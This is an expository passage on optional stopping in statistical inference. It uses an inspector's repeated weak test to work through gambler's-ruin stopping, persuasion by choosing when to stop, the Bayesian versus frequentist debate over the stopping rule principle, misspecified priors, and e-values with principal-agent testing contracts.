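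With exactly two tests, she needs two "sound" verdicts. A sound component produces them with probability 4/9 and a faulty one with probability 1/9, so her chance of signing is 5/18, or 0.278. With exactly four tests, she needs at least three "sound" verdicts. The probabilities are then 48/81 and 9/81, so her chance of signing is 0.352.

She does better with the same four tests if she stops as soon as the lead reaches 2. The lead can get there at the second test, as before, or at the fourth, if one of the first two verdicts is "faulty" and the other three are "sound". The fourth-test route adds 16/81 to the probability of signing for a sound component and 4/81 for a faulty one. The totals are 52/81 and 13/81, so her overall chance of signing is 65/162, or 0.401.

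The table shows where she would expect to end up in 162 inspections.

| Final credence | Exactly two tests | Exactly four tests | Up to four tests, stopping at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 48 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 1/17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Inspections that end with a signature | 45 | 57 | 65 |

The average credence is 0.5 in every column. In the last column, for example, the credences sum to 52 + 20 + 8 + 1 = 81, which is half of 162.

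The gain from stopping comes from the 45 inspections that begin with two "sound" verdicts. If she ran two more tests in each, she would expect 17 to end at a credence of 16/17, 20 to end back at 0.8 and 8 to fall to 0.5. Those results average 0.8, so stopping early doesn't change her expected credence. It helps her because a higher credence would be of no use to her, while a fall would lose her the signature.

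Now remove the limit on tests. Let r be the chance that the lead ever rises by 1 from wherever it is. Either the next verdict is "sound", or the lead drops by 1 and then has to rise twice. For a faulty component, this gives

r = 1/3 + 2/3 × r²,

which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. The lead on a faulty component falls by 1/3 per test on average, so it may well never recover, and this rules out 1. To reach 2, it has to rise by 1 twice, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. For a sound component, the equation is r = 2/3 + 1/3 × r², and its solutions are 1 and 2. Only 1 can be a probability, so the inspector eventually signs for every sound component. Her overall chance of signing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, the most that any plan can give her.

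A similar equation gives the average number of tests. If a sound component needs m tests on average to raise the lead by 1, then m = 1 + 1/3 × 2m, because one time in three the first test lowers the lead, which must then rise by 2. So m is 3, and she signs for a sound component after six tests on average.

The faulty components she signs for also take six tests on average. Every sequence of verdicts, of any length, that first brings the lead to 2 is four times as likely for a sound component as for a faulty one. A signature after 30 tests is therefore as strong evidence of soundness as a signature after two.

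### Where the bad news goes

An inspector with no limit on testing starts with a credence of 0.5 that a component is sound, and stops only when her credence reaches 0.8. On average, 5/8 of her inspections end this way, and the other 3/8 never end. In those that never end, the component is always faulty, and her credence sinks towards zero without reaching it. If those inspections count as zero, her average credence is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5.

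The missing bad news becomes visible if she can run only a fixed number of tests and stops early when her confidence reaches 0.8.

| Most tests allowed | Chance of signing | Average credence when she fails to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.385 |
| 4 | 0.401 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 0.470 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| No limit | 0.625 | Tends to 0 |

With each extension, she fails less often, but her failures leave her more confident that the component is faulty. At 20 tests, her expected credence is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. An employer who saw only the signed certificates would not see the failures. Four in five of the certified components would be sound, as her credence implies, but 95 percent of the uncertified ones would be faulty.

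Most of the benefit comes early. Ten tests already give her 87 percent of the chance that unlimited testing would.

### Giving up

A real inspector will at some point give up on a component. Suppose she stops when her credence rises to c or falls to a give-up level l. She is then certain to stop eventually, because a random walk with steps like hers cannot stay between two fixed levels forever.

To find her chance of signing, count each finished inspection at its final credence and each unfinished one at its current credence. The average is p after any number of tests. As testing continues, the chance that she is still going shrinks to zero. A credence can't exceed 1, so the contribution of unfinished inspections shrinks to zero too. If q is her chance of ending at c, then

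q × c + (1 − q) × l = p, so

q = (p − l) / (c − l).

This is the gambler's ruin problem, which dates back at least to a letter from Blaise Pascal to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, with credence in place of money. The economists Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derive the formula for repeated tests like the inspector's and give separate versions for each state. A fraction c of the crossings happen when the hypothesis is true, so

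chance of crossing if H is true = q × c / p,

chance of crossing if H is false = q × (1 − c) / (1 − p).

The next table applies these formulas to the inspector.

| Lead at which she gives up | Credence at that point | Chance of signing | If sound | If faulty | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 0.357 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 1.9 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| −3 | 1/9 | 0.565 | 0.903 | 0.226 | 5.1 |
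| −4 | 1/17 | 0.595 | 0.952 | 0.238 | 6.4 |
| Never | – | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 | Infinite |

Each further drop in credence that she tolerates before giving up means paying for more tests and gains her less. If a signature is worth 100 to her and each test costs 3, she should give up at a lead of −3. If each test costs 5, she should give up at −2, which lowers her chance of signing to 0.5 and makes her abandon one sound component in five. If each test costs more than about 18.5, she should not start testing.

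Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study the same trade-off in drug approval. A company pays for research, the results are public, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. When the company can ask for approval only once, it asks as soon as the regulator's credence is high enough for her to approve. It abandons the drug if her credence falls to a lower level, which depends on the cost of research. Research costs and impatience both lower the company's payoff, since it values a late approval less than an early one. As both shrink to zero, its payoff approaches that of the best experiment it could have designed.

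A regulator who can demand more evidence holds out for a higher credence, since she does not pay for the research. But the company then gives up sooner, so she learns more about drugs that look good and less about drugs that look bad. Henry and Ottaviani show that if she can commit to a standard in advance, she should set it below the level she would otherwise hold out for, to keep the company testing.

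### Jumping past the threshold

The formula for q assumes that the agent's credence lands exactly on one of her two levels. This works for the weak test because a lead of 2 happens to correspond to 0.8. With other tests, the inspector's credence may jump past the threshold. If she has no limit, her chance of signing is then 0.5 divided by the credence she reaches.

| How often the test is right | Credence when she first crosses 0.8 | Chance of signing, no limit | Average tests for a sound component |
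|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.802 | 0.623 | 1,750 |
| 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.556 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.556 | 1.25 |

If tests cost nothing, an inspector who wants only to sign would prefer the weak test to one that is right 90 percent of the time, because a favorable result on the stronger test raises confidence higher than signing requires.

Small changes in the rule can matter for the same reason. If her employer raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.81, she would need a lead of 3 on the weak test, and her chance of reaching it would drop from 0.625 to 0.5625.

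Brocas and Carrillo avoid this complication by letting the lead take any value, not just whole numbers. The reliability of the test then affects how quickly the agent reaches one of her levels but not which one she reaches. They call this assumption a strong mathematical abuse but defend it when each test carries little information. The row for the 51 percent test supports their defense, since it comes within 0.002 of the limit, though she would need 1,750 tests on average to certify a sound component.

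### Stopping as a way of designing a test

Seen from outside, the unlimited stopping rule is itself a test that passes every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones. These are exactly the error rates the inspector would have requested from a laboratory.

The plan of up to four tests also has a laboratory equivalent. A technician could run all four tests every time, then report "pass" if "sound" leads by at least two or if the verdicts are "sound", "sound", "faulty", "faulty" in that order. That sequence counts as a pass because the inspector would have signed after the first two verdicts. The same components pass as under the inspector's stopping rule, and a pass raises her credence to the same 0.8. When she stops early, she doesn't see the later verdicts, which the technician would have left out of the report.

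When evidence comes in whole tests, she can produce only some sets of posteriors by choosing when to stop. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem*, consider evidence that arrives as a continuous, noisy signal. The signal drifts steadily up if the hypothesis is true and down if it is false, and the agent's credence moves without jumps. They show that the agent can then produce any distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior by choosing the right stopping rule. Designed experiments can produce the same distributions, so the prosecutor who wanted convictions could have used an ordinary stream of evidence and chosen when to end the investigation.

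For example, one plan the inspector could give a laboratory left her credence at 0.8 with probability 0.5, at 0.4 with probability 0.25 and at 0 with probability 0.25. To get the same result by stopping, she first watches the evidence until her credence reaches either 0.8 or 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0. The formula gives each a probability of (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. If she reaches 0.8, she stops. If she reaches 0.2, she keeps watching until her credence either rises to 0.4 or tends to 0, again with equal probability. She has to remember whether her credence has already reached 0.2, because it also passes through 0.4 on the way down, when she should not stop yet.

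Her credence never reaches 0. Morris and Strack prove that an agent can end up certain that a claim is true or false only if she has some chance of watching forever. In practice, she could give up at a credence such as 0.01 and lose little. From a prior of 0.5, her chance of reaching 0.8 would be 0.49 / 0.79, or 0.620.

Morris and Strack also find that the average time an agent spends watching depends only on the posteriors she ends with and their probabilities, not on the rule that produced them. The same is true of the number of weak tests. A sound component raises the lead by 1/3 per test on average, so the average number of tests is three times the average final lead. For a faulty component, it is three times the average final deficit. If x is her final credence, weighting the two cases by x and 1 − x gives

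average number of tests = 3 × the average of (2x − 1) × log₂(x / (1 − x)).

A final credence of 0.8 or 0.2 contributes 1.2 to the average, which yields the 3.6 tests in the table above for an inspector who stops at 0.2. The contribution grows without limit as the final credence x approaches 0 or 1, so reaching certainty would take an infinite number of tests.

The agent doesn't have to commit to the stopping rule in advance. Under simple rules with an upper and a lower level, she wants to continue while her credence is between them and to stop once it reaches either. And when she stops early, there is no fuller result she could ask for, as there would be with a blurred laboratory report.

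The equivalence depends on there being only two states. If a component could be sound or have any of several faults, and the inspector had only one gauge, her credences would depend only on the gauge's accumulated reading and the time elapsed. Morris and Strack show that with four or more states, a designed experiment can produce some sets of posteriors that she cannot reach by choosing when to stop reading the gauge.

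### Choosing between the two under time pressure

The equivalence can also fail when there is a deadline. If the inspector can run at most six weak tests and stops when her credence reaches 0.8, she has a 0.470 chance of signing. Suppose instead that a technician runs all six tests and reports "pass" whenever "sound" leads by at least two, and in 17 out of 40 ties. A pass still raises her credence to 0.8, but her chance of getting one is 0.484.

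The stopping rule does worse because it sometimes makes the inspector sign after two "sound" verdicts when the next four would all have been "faulty". The technician fails those components and passes more of the components with tied verdicts, which are more likely to be sound. But the technician always runs six tests, while the inspector averages 4.6 if she stops at the threshold, so stopping is better if tests are expensive enough.

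Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, examine this choice for a sender who can both blur the evidence and decide when to stop providing it. The sender incurs a penalty for delay, and each further unit of delay adds at least as much to the penalty as the last. They prove that the sender loses nothing by showing all the evidence as it arrives and persuading only by choosing when to stop. Blurring slows learning or makes its duration less predictable, and both raise the expected penalty. When the penalty for delay is higher, the sender stops sooner and persuades less often. A clearer signal has the opposite effect.

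Their proof requires that the receiver's credence at any time reflect no more than she could have learned by then from the raw evidence. They construct an example, much like the technician's report, in which this condition fails. A sender facing a deadline stores up evidence, then quickly reports only which hypothesis it favours. The report combines strong evidence with moderately good evidence that would not have reached the threshold by itself, and it persuades more often than any stopping rule.

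Even a sender who hides the raw evidence is, in a sense, choosing when to stop. *Persuading while Learning* (2024) considers a sender who learns privately about a product over time and wants the receiver to adopt it. The sender can replace any scheme of reports with a recommendation in each period to either adopt or wait. The scheme is then a possibly random rule for when to stop recommending waiting.

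### Influence through public ignorance

*Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) models how someone can influence a group without knowing more than its members. A leader decides how long to gather evidence, which everyone sees as it comes in. When he stops, a decision-maker acts on what they have both learned. The paper's examples include a chair who decides when to end a discussion and call a vote, a president who picks an election date, and a newspaper that decides when to bring its reporters home from abroad.

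Suppose a hiring committee will give a candidate a permanent post if its credence that she is good is at least 0.8, a temporary contract if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and nothing if it is lower. Its credence starts at 0.6. The chair wants her hired whether or not she is good, and values a permanent post at 10.

He should end the discussion if the committee's credence reaches 0.8. If it falls to 0.4, his best choice depends on how much he values a temporary contract. Continuing from there gives the committee a 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 chance of eventually reaching 0.8, which is worth 5 to him. If he values a temporary contract at 3, he keeps going, and from the start he has a 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 chance of getting her a permanent post. If he values it at 7, he calls the vote at 0.4. She then gets a permanent post or a temporary contract with equal probability, which is worth 8.5 to him on average. If the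 discussion always revealed the truth, his expected value would be 6.

The committee gains less from the discussion than it could. If a temporary contract is worth 1 to its members, their expected payoffs are as follows.

| How the chair runs the discussion | Expected payoff to the committee |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 1 |
| Stops at 0.4 or 0.8 | 1 |
| Stops only at 0.8 or near-certainty that she is bad | 1.17 |
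| Continues until the truth is clear | 1.42 |

A chair who stops at 0.4 or 0.8 leaves the committee indifferent between two options, so its members have learned something but are no better off for it. Even if they know exactly what he is doing, they can't infer anything from his decision to call the vote, because he has seen only what they have seen. If he were withholding a document, they could infer something from that. They also have no reason to ignore the evidence he lets them hear.

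The chair's influence depends on the committee having only a few options. If the candidate's chance of a post rose in proportion to the committee's credence, the chair would gain nothing by controlling the discussion, because he cannot change the committee's expected credence.

It also depends on the decision-maker having no cheap way to find out more. Brocas and Carrillo let her pay to learn the truth after the leader stops. Suppose she starts at 0.5, would take the leader's preferred action at 0.8 and its opposite at 0.2, and can learn the truth for a tenth of what the safe middle option is worth to her. If the leader stops at 0.8, she will pay to find out. To prevent this, he has to keep revealing evidence until her credence reaches 0.92, which lowers his chance of success from 0.625 to 0.543. In equilibrium she never pays, but the possibility makes him reveal more. His advantage disappears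 as the price of learning the truth falls to zero. According to USC, where Brocas and Carrillo work, they also found that competition between media outlets weakens this influence and can sometimes eliminate it.

One person can play both roles, as the inspector does. Heese and Chen's *Fishing for Good News* uses the same pair of stopping levels to model someone who would profit from a choice and wants to believe that it harms nobody. Such a person has no rival outlet to supply more evidence after she stops.

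## Whether confidence reached this way can be trusted

An inspector who can repeat her weak test without limit eventually signs off on every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones, always at a credence of 0.8. Under the stopping rule principle, that 0.8 deserves as much trust as it would if she had fixed the number of tests in advance, because the evidence in a set of data does not depend on the rule for when to stop collecting them. Most Bayesians accept this principle, but classical statisticians, who judge a method by how often it leads to error, reject it.

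### Why the stopping rule cancels

Suppose the inspector gets the verdicts "sound", "faulty", "sound", "sound" and then stops. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, splits the probability of such a record into two factors. One is the probability of the verdicts, which is 8/81 if the component is sound and 2/81 if it is faulty. The other, which we can call s, is the probability that she continues after each of the first three verdicts and stops after the fourth. She decides by looking only at the verdicts, so s is the same for a sound component as for a faulty one, and

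likelihood ratio = (8/81 × s) / (2/81 × s) = 4.

The rule would not cancel if it carried information of its own. If a colleague who had seen a crack told her when to stop, s would differ between sound and faulty components, and she would have to treat the instruction as evidence. The principle excludes such cases but still allows a lot of freedom. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that researchers may stop when they get tired, run out of money or feel that they have proved their point.

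Because the inspector always signs at the same likelihood ratio, the stopping rule does not change the proportion of signed components that are sound. In 162 inspections with exactly two tests each, she would expect to sign for 36 sound components and 9 faulty ones. With up to four tests, stopping when her credence reaches 0.8, she would expect to sign for 52 sound components and 13 faulty ones. Either way, 80 percent of the components she signs for are sound, so her credence of 0.8 is calibrated.

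The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder checked this by simulation in 2014, and de Heide and Grünwald repeated his simulation in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2018). They simulated 20,000 experiments in which the true effect was zero and 20,000 in which they drew it at random from a bell curve, and calculated the posterior odds for each. Among experiments that produced odds of 3.5 to 1 for no effect, there should be about 3.5 times as many without an effect as with one. The proportions matched the odds at every level. They also matched when Rouder stopped each experiment as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or at 25 observations.

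### The objection from error rates

A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends on what other data the experiment could have produced, and therefore on the stopping rule.

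Fletcher uses an example in which two biologists test whether half of a fruit fly population has white eyes. Each catches 12 flies, 9 with white eyes and 3 with red. The first had planned to catch 12 flies and gets a p-value of 0.07. The second had planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly and gets 0.03. Only the second may reject the null hypothesis, though their counts are the same.

Classical statisticians have a good reason to take the stopping rule into account, though Bayesians find this absurd. A researcher who could ignore the rule would be certain to reject a true null hypothesis if he kept collecting data long enough. Suppose he checks after every observation and stops once his result is at least 1.96 standard deviations from what the null hypothesis predicts, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. Each time his sample grows tenfold, the new observations far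 outnumber the old ones and give him a nearly independent chance of reaching the threshold, so he will eventually reach it if there is no limit on the sample size.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2014), describes an experimenter who reaches a statistically significant result on trial 169. Even one extra look at the data can raise the rate of false positives. Fletcher cites simulations in which it rose by about half when researchers collected 20 observations per group and added 10 more if the result was not yet significant.

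The medical statistician Peter Armitage asked Savage in 1959 whether a Bayesian could be misled in the same way. Armitage thought so. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), which records their discussion, he warned, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Savage replied that sampling until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion is as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine.

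Savage's example was an urn with either three red balls and one black or three black balls and one red. Someone draws balls, putting each one back, and hopes to get a likelihood ratio above 10 in favour of the mostly red urn. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so he needs to have drawn three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that he never reaches that lead is 26/27. Under the general limit, we would know only that this probability is at least 9/10.

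Mayo's 169 trials look different in a Bayesian analysis too. If Rouder's two hypotheses start at even odds, a result 1.96 standard deviations from zero favours an effect by 1.7 to 1 after 10 observations, but favours no effect by 1.9 to 1 after 169, because an effect of the size expected under the alternative would by then have shown up much more clearly. A Bayesian can ignore the experimenter's plan but not how long the experiment ran, since the number of observations is part of the data.

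Savage learned the stopping rule principle in 1952 from the statistician George Barnard, and at first thought it scandalous. Barnard had argued that people judging an experiment cannot see the experimenter's intentions. By 1959 Barnard accepted the principle only for comparisons between definite hypotheses. Someone who tests a single hypothesis without a definite alternative has no likelihood ratio from which the stopping rule could cancel out. If someone set out to demonstrate extrasensory perception by continuing until the results reached a significance level of 1 in 10,000, Barnard would ask how long it took.

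Mayo calls the complaint about locked-up intentions the "argument from intentions". In work with Michael Kruse that Fletcher quotes, she objects that ignoring stopping rules can lead to a high probability of error that the reported strength of the evidence does not reflect. That probability depends on the procedure, not on the experimenter's intentions.

Steele, in *Persistent Experimenters, Stopping Rules, and Statistical Inference*, explains in Bayesian terms why persistent experimenters arouse suspicion. The choice of a stopping rule can reveal something about the experimenter. If a company tests its product until a result looks good, an outsider may suspect that it doubted the product, and a Bayesian can treat this as evidence. When the experimenter and the judge are the same person, as with the inspector, there is no hidden doubt to detect. Fletcher replies that honest enthusiasts can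 also use unreliable methods. Mayo and Kruse add that someone might persist because he knows the effect is real.

Fletcher's own argument uses reliability rather than p-values, where an experiment is reliable if it seldom supports a false hypothesis. Suppose either 50 or 60 percent of the flies have white eyes. One biologist catches a single fly. Another keeps catching flies until the evidence favours 60 percent or she has caught seven. If the true figure is 50 percent, the first biologist will end up favouring 60 percent half the time, and the second will do so 73 percent of the time. Yet if the first fly each catches has white eyes, both stop after one fly, and under the stopping rule principle they have equally good evidence. Fletcher thinks that such a large difference in reliability should make some difference to the evidence.

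One answer is that both biologists have very little evidence. A single white-eyed fly has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a credence of 0.5 only to 0.545. The persistent biologist gets small gains like this more often, but when she fails, her credence falls to 0.41 or lower. A single red-eyed fly would have lowered it only to 0.44.

Bayesians could also account for reliability in how they measure support. As Fletcher notes, the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in 2003 that a Bayesian measure of support always obeys the principle if it depends only on the prior and the posterior, but other measures might not. Adopting one of those other measures would change how the inspector describes her evidence, but her posterior would still be 0.8 and she could still sign.

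James Berger and Robert Wolpert argue that anyone who rejects the principle will sometimes follow a plan that does worse on average than another available plan, whichever hypothesis is true. They assume that if a coin toss selects one of two experiments, only the experiment performed bears on the hypothesis. Fletcher accepts that anyone who wants evidence to reflect reliability in a strong sense must give up this assumption. That seems a serious drawback. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose between her weak test and one that is right 90 percent of the time, and the coin selects the better test. The whole procedure, including the coin toss, is right only 78 percent of the time, but it would be strange for her to trust the better test less because she might have used the other one.

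### Two ways to read the same table

The two sides answer different questions. If the inspector tests 80 components without a limit and half of them are sound, she can expect these results.

| Component | Signed | Never signed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Faulty | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The Bayesian correctly calculates that the probability of a signed component being sound is 40 out of 50, while the classical statistician, also correctly, calculates that the probability of a faulty component being signed is 10 out of 40.

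*Evidence in Sequential Trials* describes a stalemate in which each side judges the other by its own standards, and proposes separating what matters before an experiment from what matters after it. A customer who has bought a signed component needs the 80 percent figure, while a manager choosing a testing procedure also needs the 25 percent figure, because it stays the same regardless of how many components are sound.

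### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the inspector assumes that half the components are sound, but only 10 percent are. She still signs for every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones, or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5 percent of the total. Only 0.1 / 0.325, or about 31 percent, of the signed components are sound, though her credence that each one is sound is 0.8.

| Components that are sound | Components she signs for | Signed components that are sound | Faulty components she signs for |
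|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 97% | 25% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 80% | 25% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 31% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.8% | 4% | 25% |

These signatures would be just as untrustworthy without optional stopping. If she ran exactly two tests on each component, 31 percent of those she signed for would again be sound, because each signature would still rest on a likelihood ratio of 4. But she would sign for only 11 percent of the faulty components, instead of 25 percent. When the prior is wrong, stopping at the threshold doesn't change how likely each certificate is to be correct, but it more than doubles the number of bad ones.

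A decisive test would have protected her from the error, because it overrides any prior between 0 and 1. The best test for reaching her threshold is only just strong enough to take her from 0.5 to 0.8, so a favorable result doesn't justify 0.8 if her prior should have been lower. With the correct prior of 0.1, she would have needed a lead of six "sound" verdicts instead of two.

### When the test is worse than it seems

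The 25 percent figure holds for any prior, but only if the test is as accurate as she thinks. Suppose she thinks the test is right 2/3 of the time, but it is right only 60 percent of the time. She will then sign for 44 percent of the faulty components. If half of all components are sound, 69 percent of those she signs for will be sound.

In the worst case the test is pure noise, giving "sound" or "faulty" with equal probability whatever the state of the component. The chance r that the lead ever rises by 1 then satisfies

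r = 1/2 + 1/2 × r²,

whose only solution is 1. She will eventually sign for every component, with a credence of 0.8 each time, though the test has told her nothing. She has a 66 percent chance of signing within 20 tests and an 84 percent chance within 100. If she had fixed the number of tests at two, the noise would have got her signature only 25 percent of the time.

Savage's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that one of the two hypotheses describes the data correctly. She cannot detect the problem by conditionalizing, which only compares the two hypotheses with each other, but she might detect it from the full record of tests. If she first reaches a lead of two after 100 tests, she has 51 "sound" verdicts and 49 "faulty" ones. A sound component should give about 67 "sound" verdicts and a faulty one about 33. Even a sound component should give 51 or fewer only about once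 in a thousand times. Someone who sees only the certificate cannot make this check.

Errors that repeat from one test to the next, such as those caused by a scratch, have a similar effect. If the second test always agrees with the first, the inspector signs for every component whose first verdict is "sound", and only 2/3 of these are sound.

### Default priors and boundary values

The inspector's prior was an honest estimate, but researchers often use default priors, which they choose because they are convenient or conventional, without claiming to believe them. De Heide and Grünwald argue that this undermines the Bayesian assurance about stopping. Rouder's simulations drew the effects from the same bell curve that the analysis used as its prior, so they show what happens on average if the prior is right, but not what happens if a field's real effects are all small and the default prior expects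 many large ones.

De Heide and Grünwald therefore use a stricter test of whether the odds stay calibrated, in which the data come from one particular value of the unknown quantities. With nearly all default priors, the odds fail this test under optional stopping. Certain priors on quantities that both hypotheses share, such as the amount of random variation in the measurements, are an exception. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior represents her beliefs fairly well can claim to handle optional stopping fully.

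Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Harold Jeffreys devised a widely used method that derives the prior from the design of the experiment. Using this method, the biologist who planned to catch 12 flies estimates that 73 percent of the population has white eyes, while the one who waited for three red-eyed flies estimates 76 percent. A Bayesian who follows this method has already given up the stopping rule principle.

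Even when the prior is an ordinary probability distribution, an agent can be bound to reach a false conclusion if the unknown quantity has one particular value. Suppose a component is sound only if its length is below a limit, and an inspector measures it repeatedly with a gauge whose errors follow a bell curve. Her prior spreads smoothly over the possible lengths. If the length is exactly at the limit, the component is not sound. But her readings will drift above and below the limit, as the experimenter's did around zero, and her credence that the length is below it will eventually pass any threshold below 1.

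This doesn't break the limit on crossing, because a smooth prior gives probability zero to any exact length. Savage conceded to Armitage that, similarly, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that a very slightly negative quantity is positive. His defence was that this Bayesian had started out very sure that the quantity was not so close to zero.

The defence works if she really was sure. If she thinks a value of exactly zero is a serious possibility, she should give it some probability of its own, as the analysis of the 169 trials did. The mistake matters a great deal for a researcher asking whether an effect exists at all, but it may not matter much for the inspector, since a component just over the limit is probably about as safe as one just under it.

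### Evidence that allows for any stopping rule

Because priors are easy to get wrong, some statisticians prefer e-values, which need no prior for the hypothesis and still let the researcher stop collecting data at any time. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the inspector's null hypothesis is that the component is faulty. A "sound" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a "faulty" one 1/2, so the expected ratio for a faulty component is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, which makes her likelihood ratio an e-value.

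An e-process is a running measure that is an e-value no matter when the researcher stops. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/a is at most a. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that a researcher can therefore look at the results after every observation, reject the null hypothesis the first time the e-process reaches 1/a, and still have at most probability a of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

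The inspector's running likelihood ratio is an e-process, and her lead of two corresponds to a ratio of 4. If her employer will tolerate her signing for at most 5 percent of faulty components, she needs a ratio of at least 20, which takes a lead of five. She will then sign for about 3 percent of the faulty components. She will still eventually sign for all the sound ones, but each will take 15 tests on average instead of six. Even if only 10 percent of the components are sound, 78 percent of those she signs for will be sound.

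As *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out, this is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, without its lower stopping level. Many Bayesian analyses offer the same protection. Bayes factors are likelihood ratios averaged over a prior. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), they control the error rate under optional stopping if the null hypothesis is one specific distribution and the prior does not depend on the sample size, but may not otherwise.

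E-values limit how often someone rejects a true null hypothesis, but not how many of the rejected hypotheses are true. If only 1 percent of the inspector's components were sound, most of those she signed for would be faulty even at a lead of five. She also has to describe the null hypothesis correctly. If the test is noise and passes half of all components at random, her likelihood ratio grows by an expected factor of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25 with each test, so it is not an e-value and the limit no longer holds.

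She can protect herself against this by treating each verdict as weaker evidence, for example by multiplying her measure by 4/3 after "sound" and by 2/3 after "faulty". Its expected value will not grow as long as "sound" verdicts are no more likely than "faulty" ones, so even a useless test has at most a 25 percent chance of ever taking it to 4. But if the test is right two times in three, she will need between 25 and 30 tests on average, instead of six, before she signs for a sound component.

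Tests based on e-values let researchers stop at any time, but they have lower power, meaning they are less likely to detect an effect that exists. In one comparison in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), an ordinary fixed-sample test detected the effect 90 percent of the time and an e-process test 44 percent. The paper estimates that existing methods of this kind often need nearly twice the sample to match the ordinary test's power. It proposes an alternative that predicts the fixed-sample test's result. This alternative detected the effect 91 percent of the time, with a maximum sample about 2 percent larger than the ordinary test's.

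E-values lose less power when the method they are compared with also allows early stopping. In a simulated drug trial in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a standard method with 20 scheduled looks at the data had a power of 86.1 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for e-values and 68.8 percent for a Bayesian rule adjusted to control errors. The standard method requires a schedule set in advance, so e-values make the most sense when the experimenter might not keep to one.

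### Making false confidence unprofitable

Limiting the chance of a false positive to 5 percent may not be enough when the experimenter has a lot to gain. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) imagines a company that can run a drug trial for $10 million. An ineffective drug has a 5 percent chance of approval and an effective one an 80 percent chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. If there were 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones and companies tested them all, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

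Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the company's profit at an amount that depends on the evidence. The company pays the cost of the trial, C, and may earn up to C times an e-value that it chose beforehand. Since the expected e-value for an ineffective drug is at most 1, a company with such a drug can expect to earn no more than it paid. They prove that no other kind of contract has this property, and that these contracts give the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants have ineffective drugs. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) notes that a single expected value determines both whether the statistics are valid and whether applying is profitable.

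The reward does not have to rise gradually. If a company has paid $10 million, can earn at most $1 billion from a drug, and may choose any contract of this kind, its best choice is an ordinary pass-or-fail test with a 1 percent false approval rate, because $10 million is 1 percent of $1 billion. The right error rate therefore depends on how much the company can earn if the drug is approved.

Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the standards that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might use. The table gives the expected profit, in millions of dollars, from spending $50 million to test a placebo.

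| Standard for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If $10 billion | If $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | 13 |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.94% | −1 | 444 | 4,900 |

The loosest standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice. Requiring two significant trials would deter bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs.

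If a company can stop testing whenever it likes, the regulator needs a contract that works for any stopping rule. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that if the regulator pays only at the end, an ineffective product is unprofitable under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The regulator can also pay in stages. For an entry cost of $10 million, it could pay $20 million when the e-process first reaches 4 and another $100 million when it first reaches 20. An ineffective drug has at most a 1/4 chance of earning the first payment and a 1/20 chance of earning the second, so its expected reward is at most $5 million + $5 million = $10 million, the same as the entry cost.

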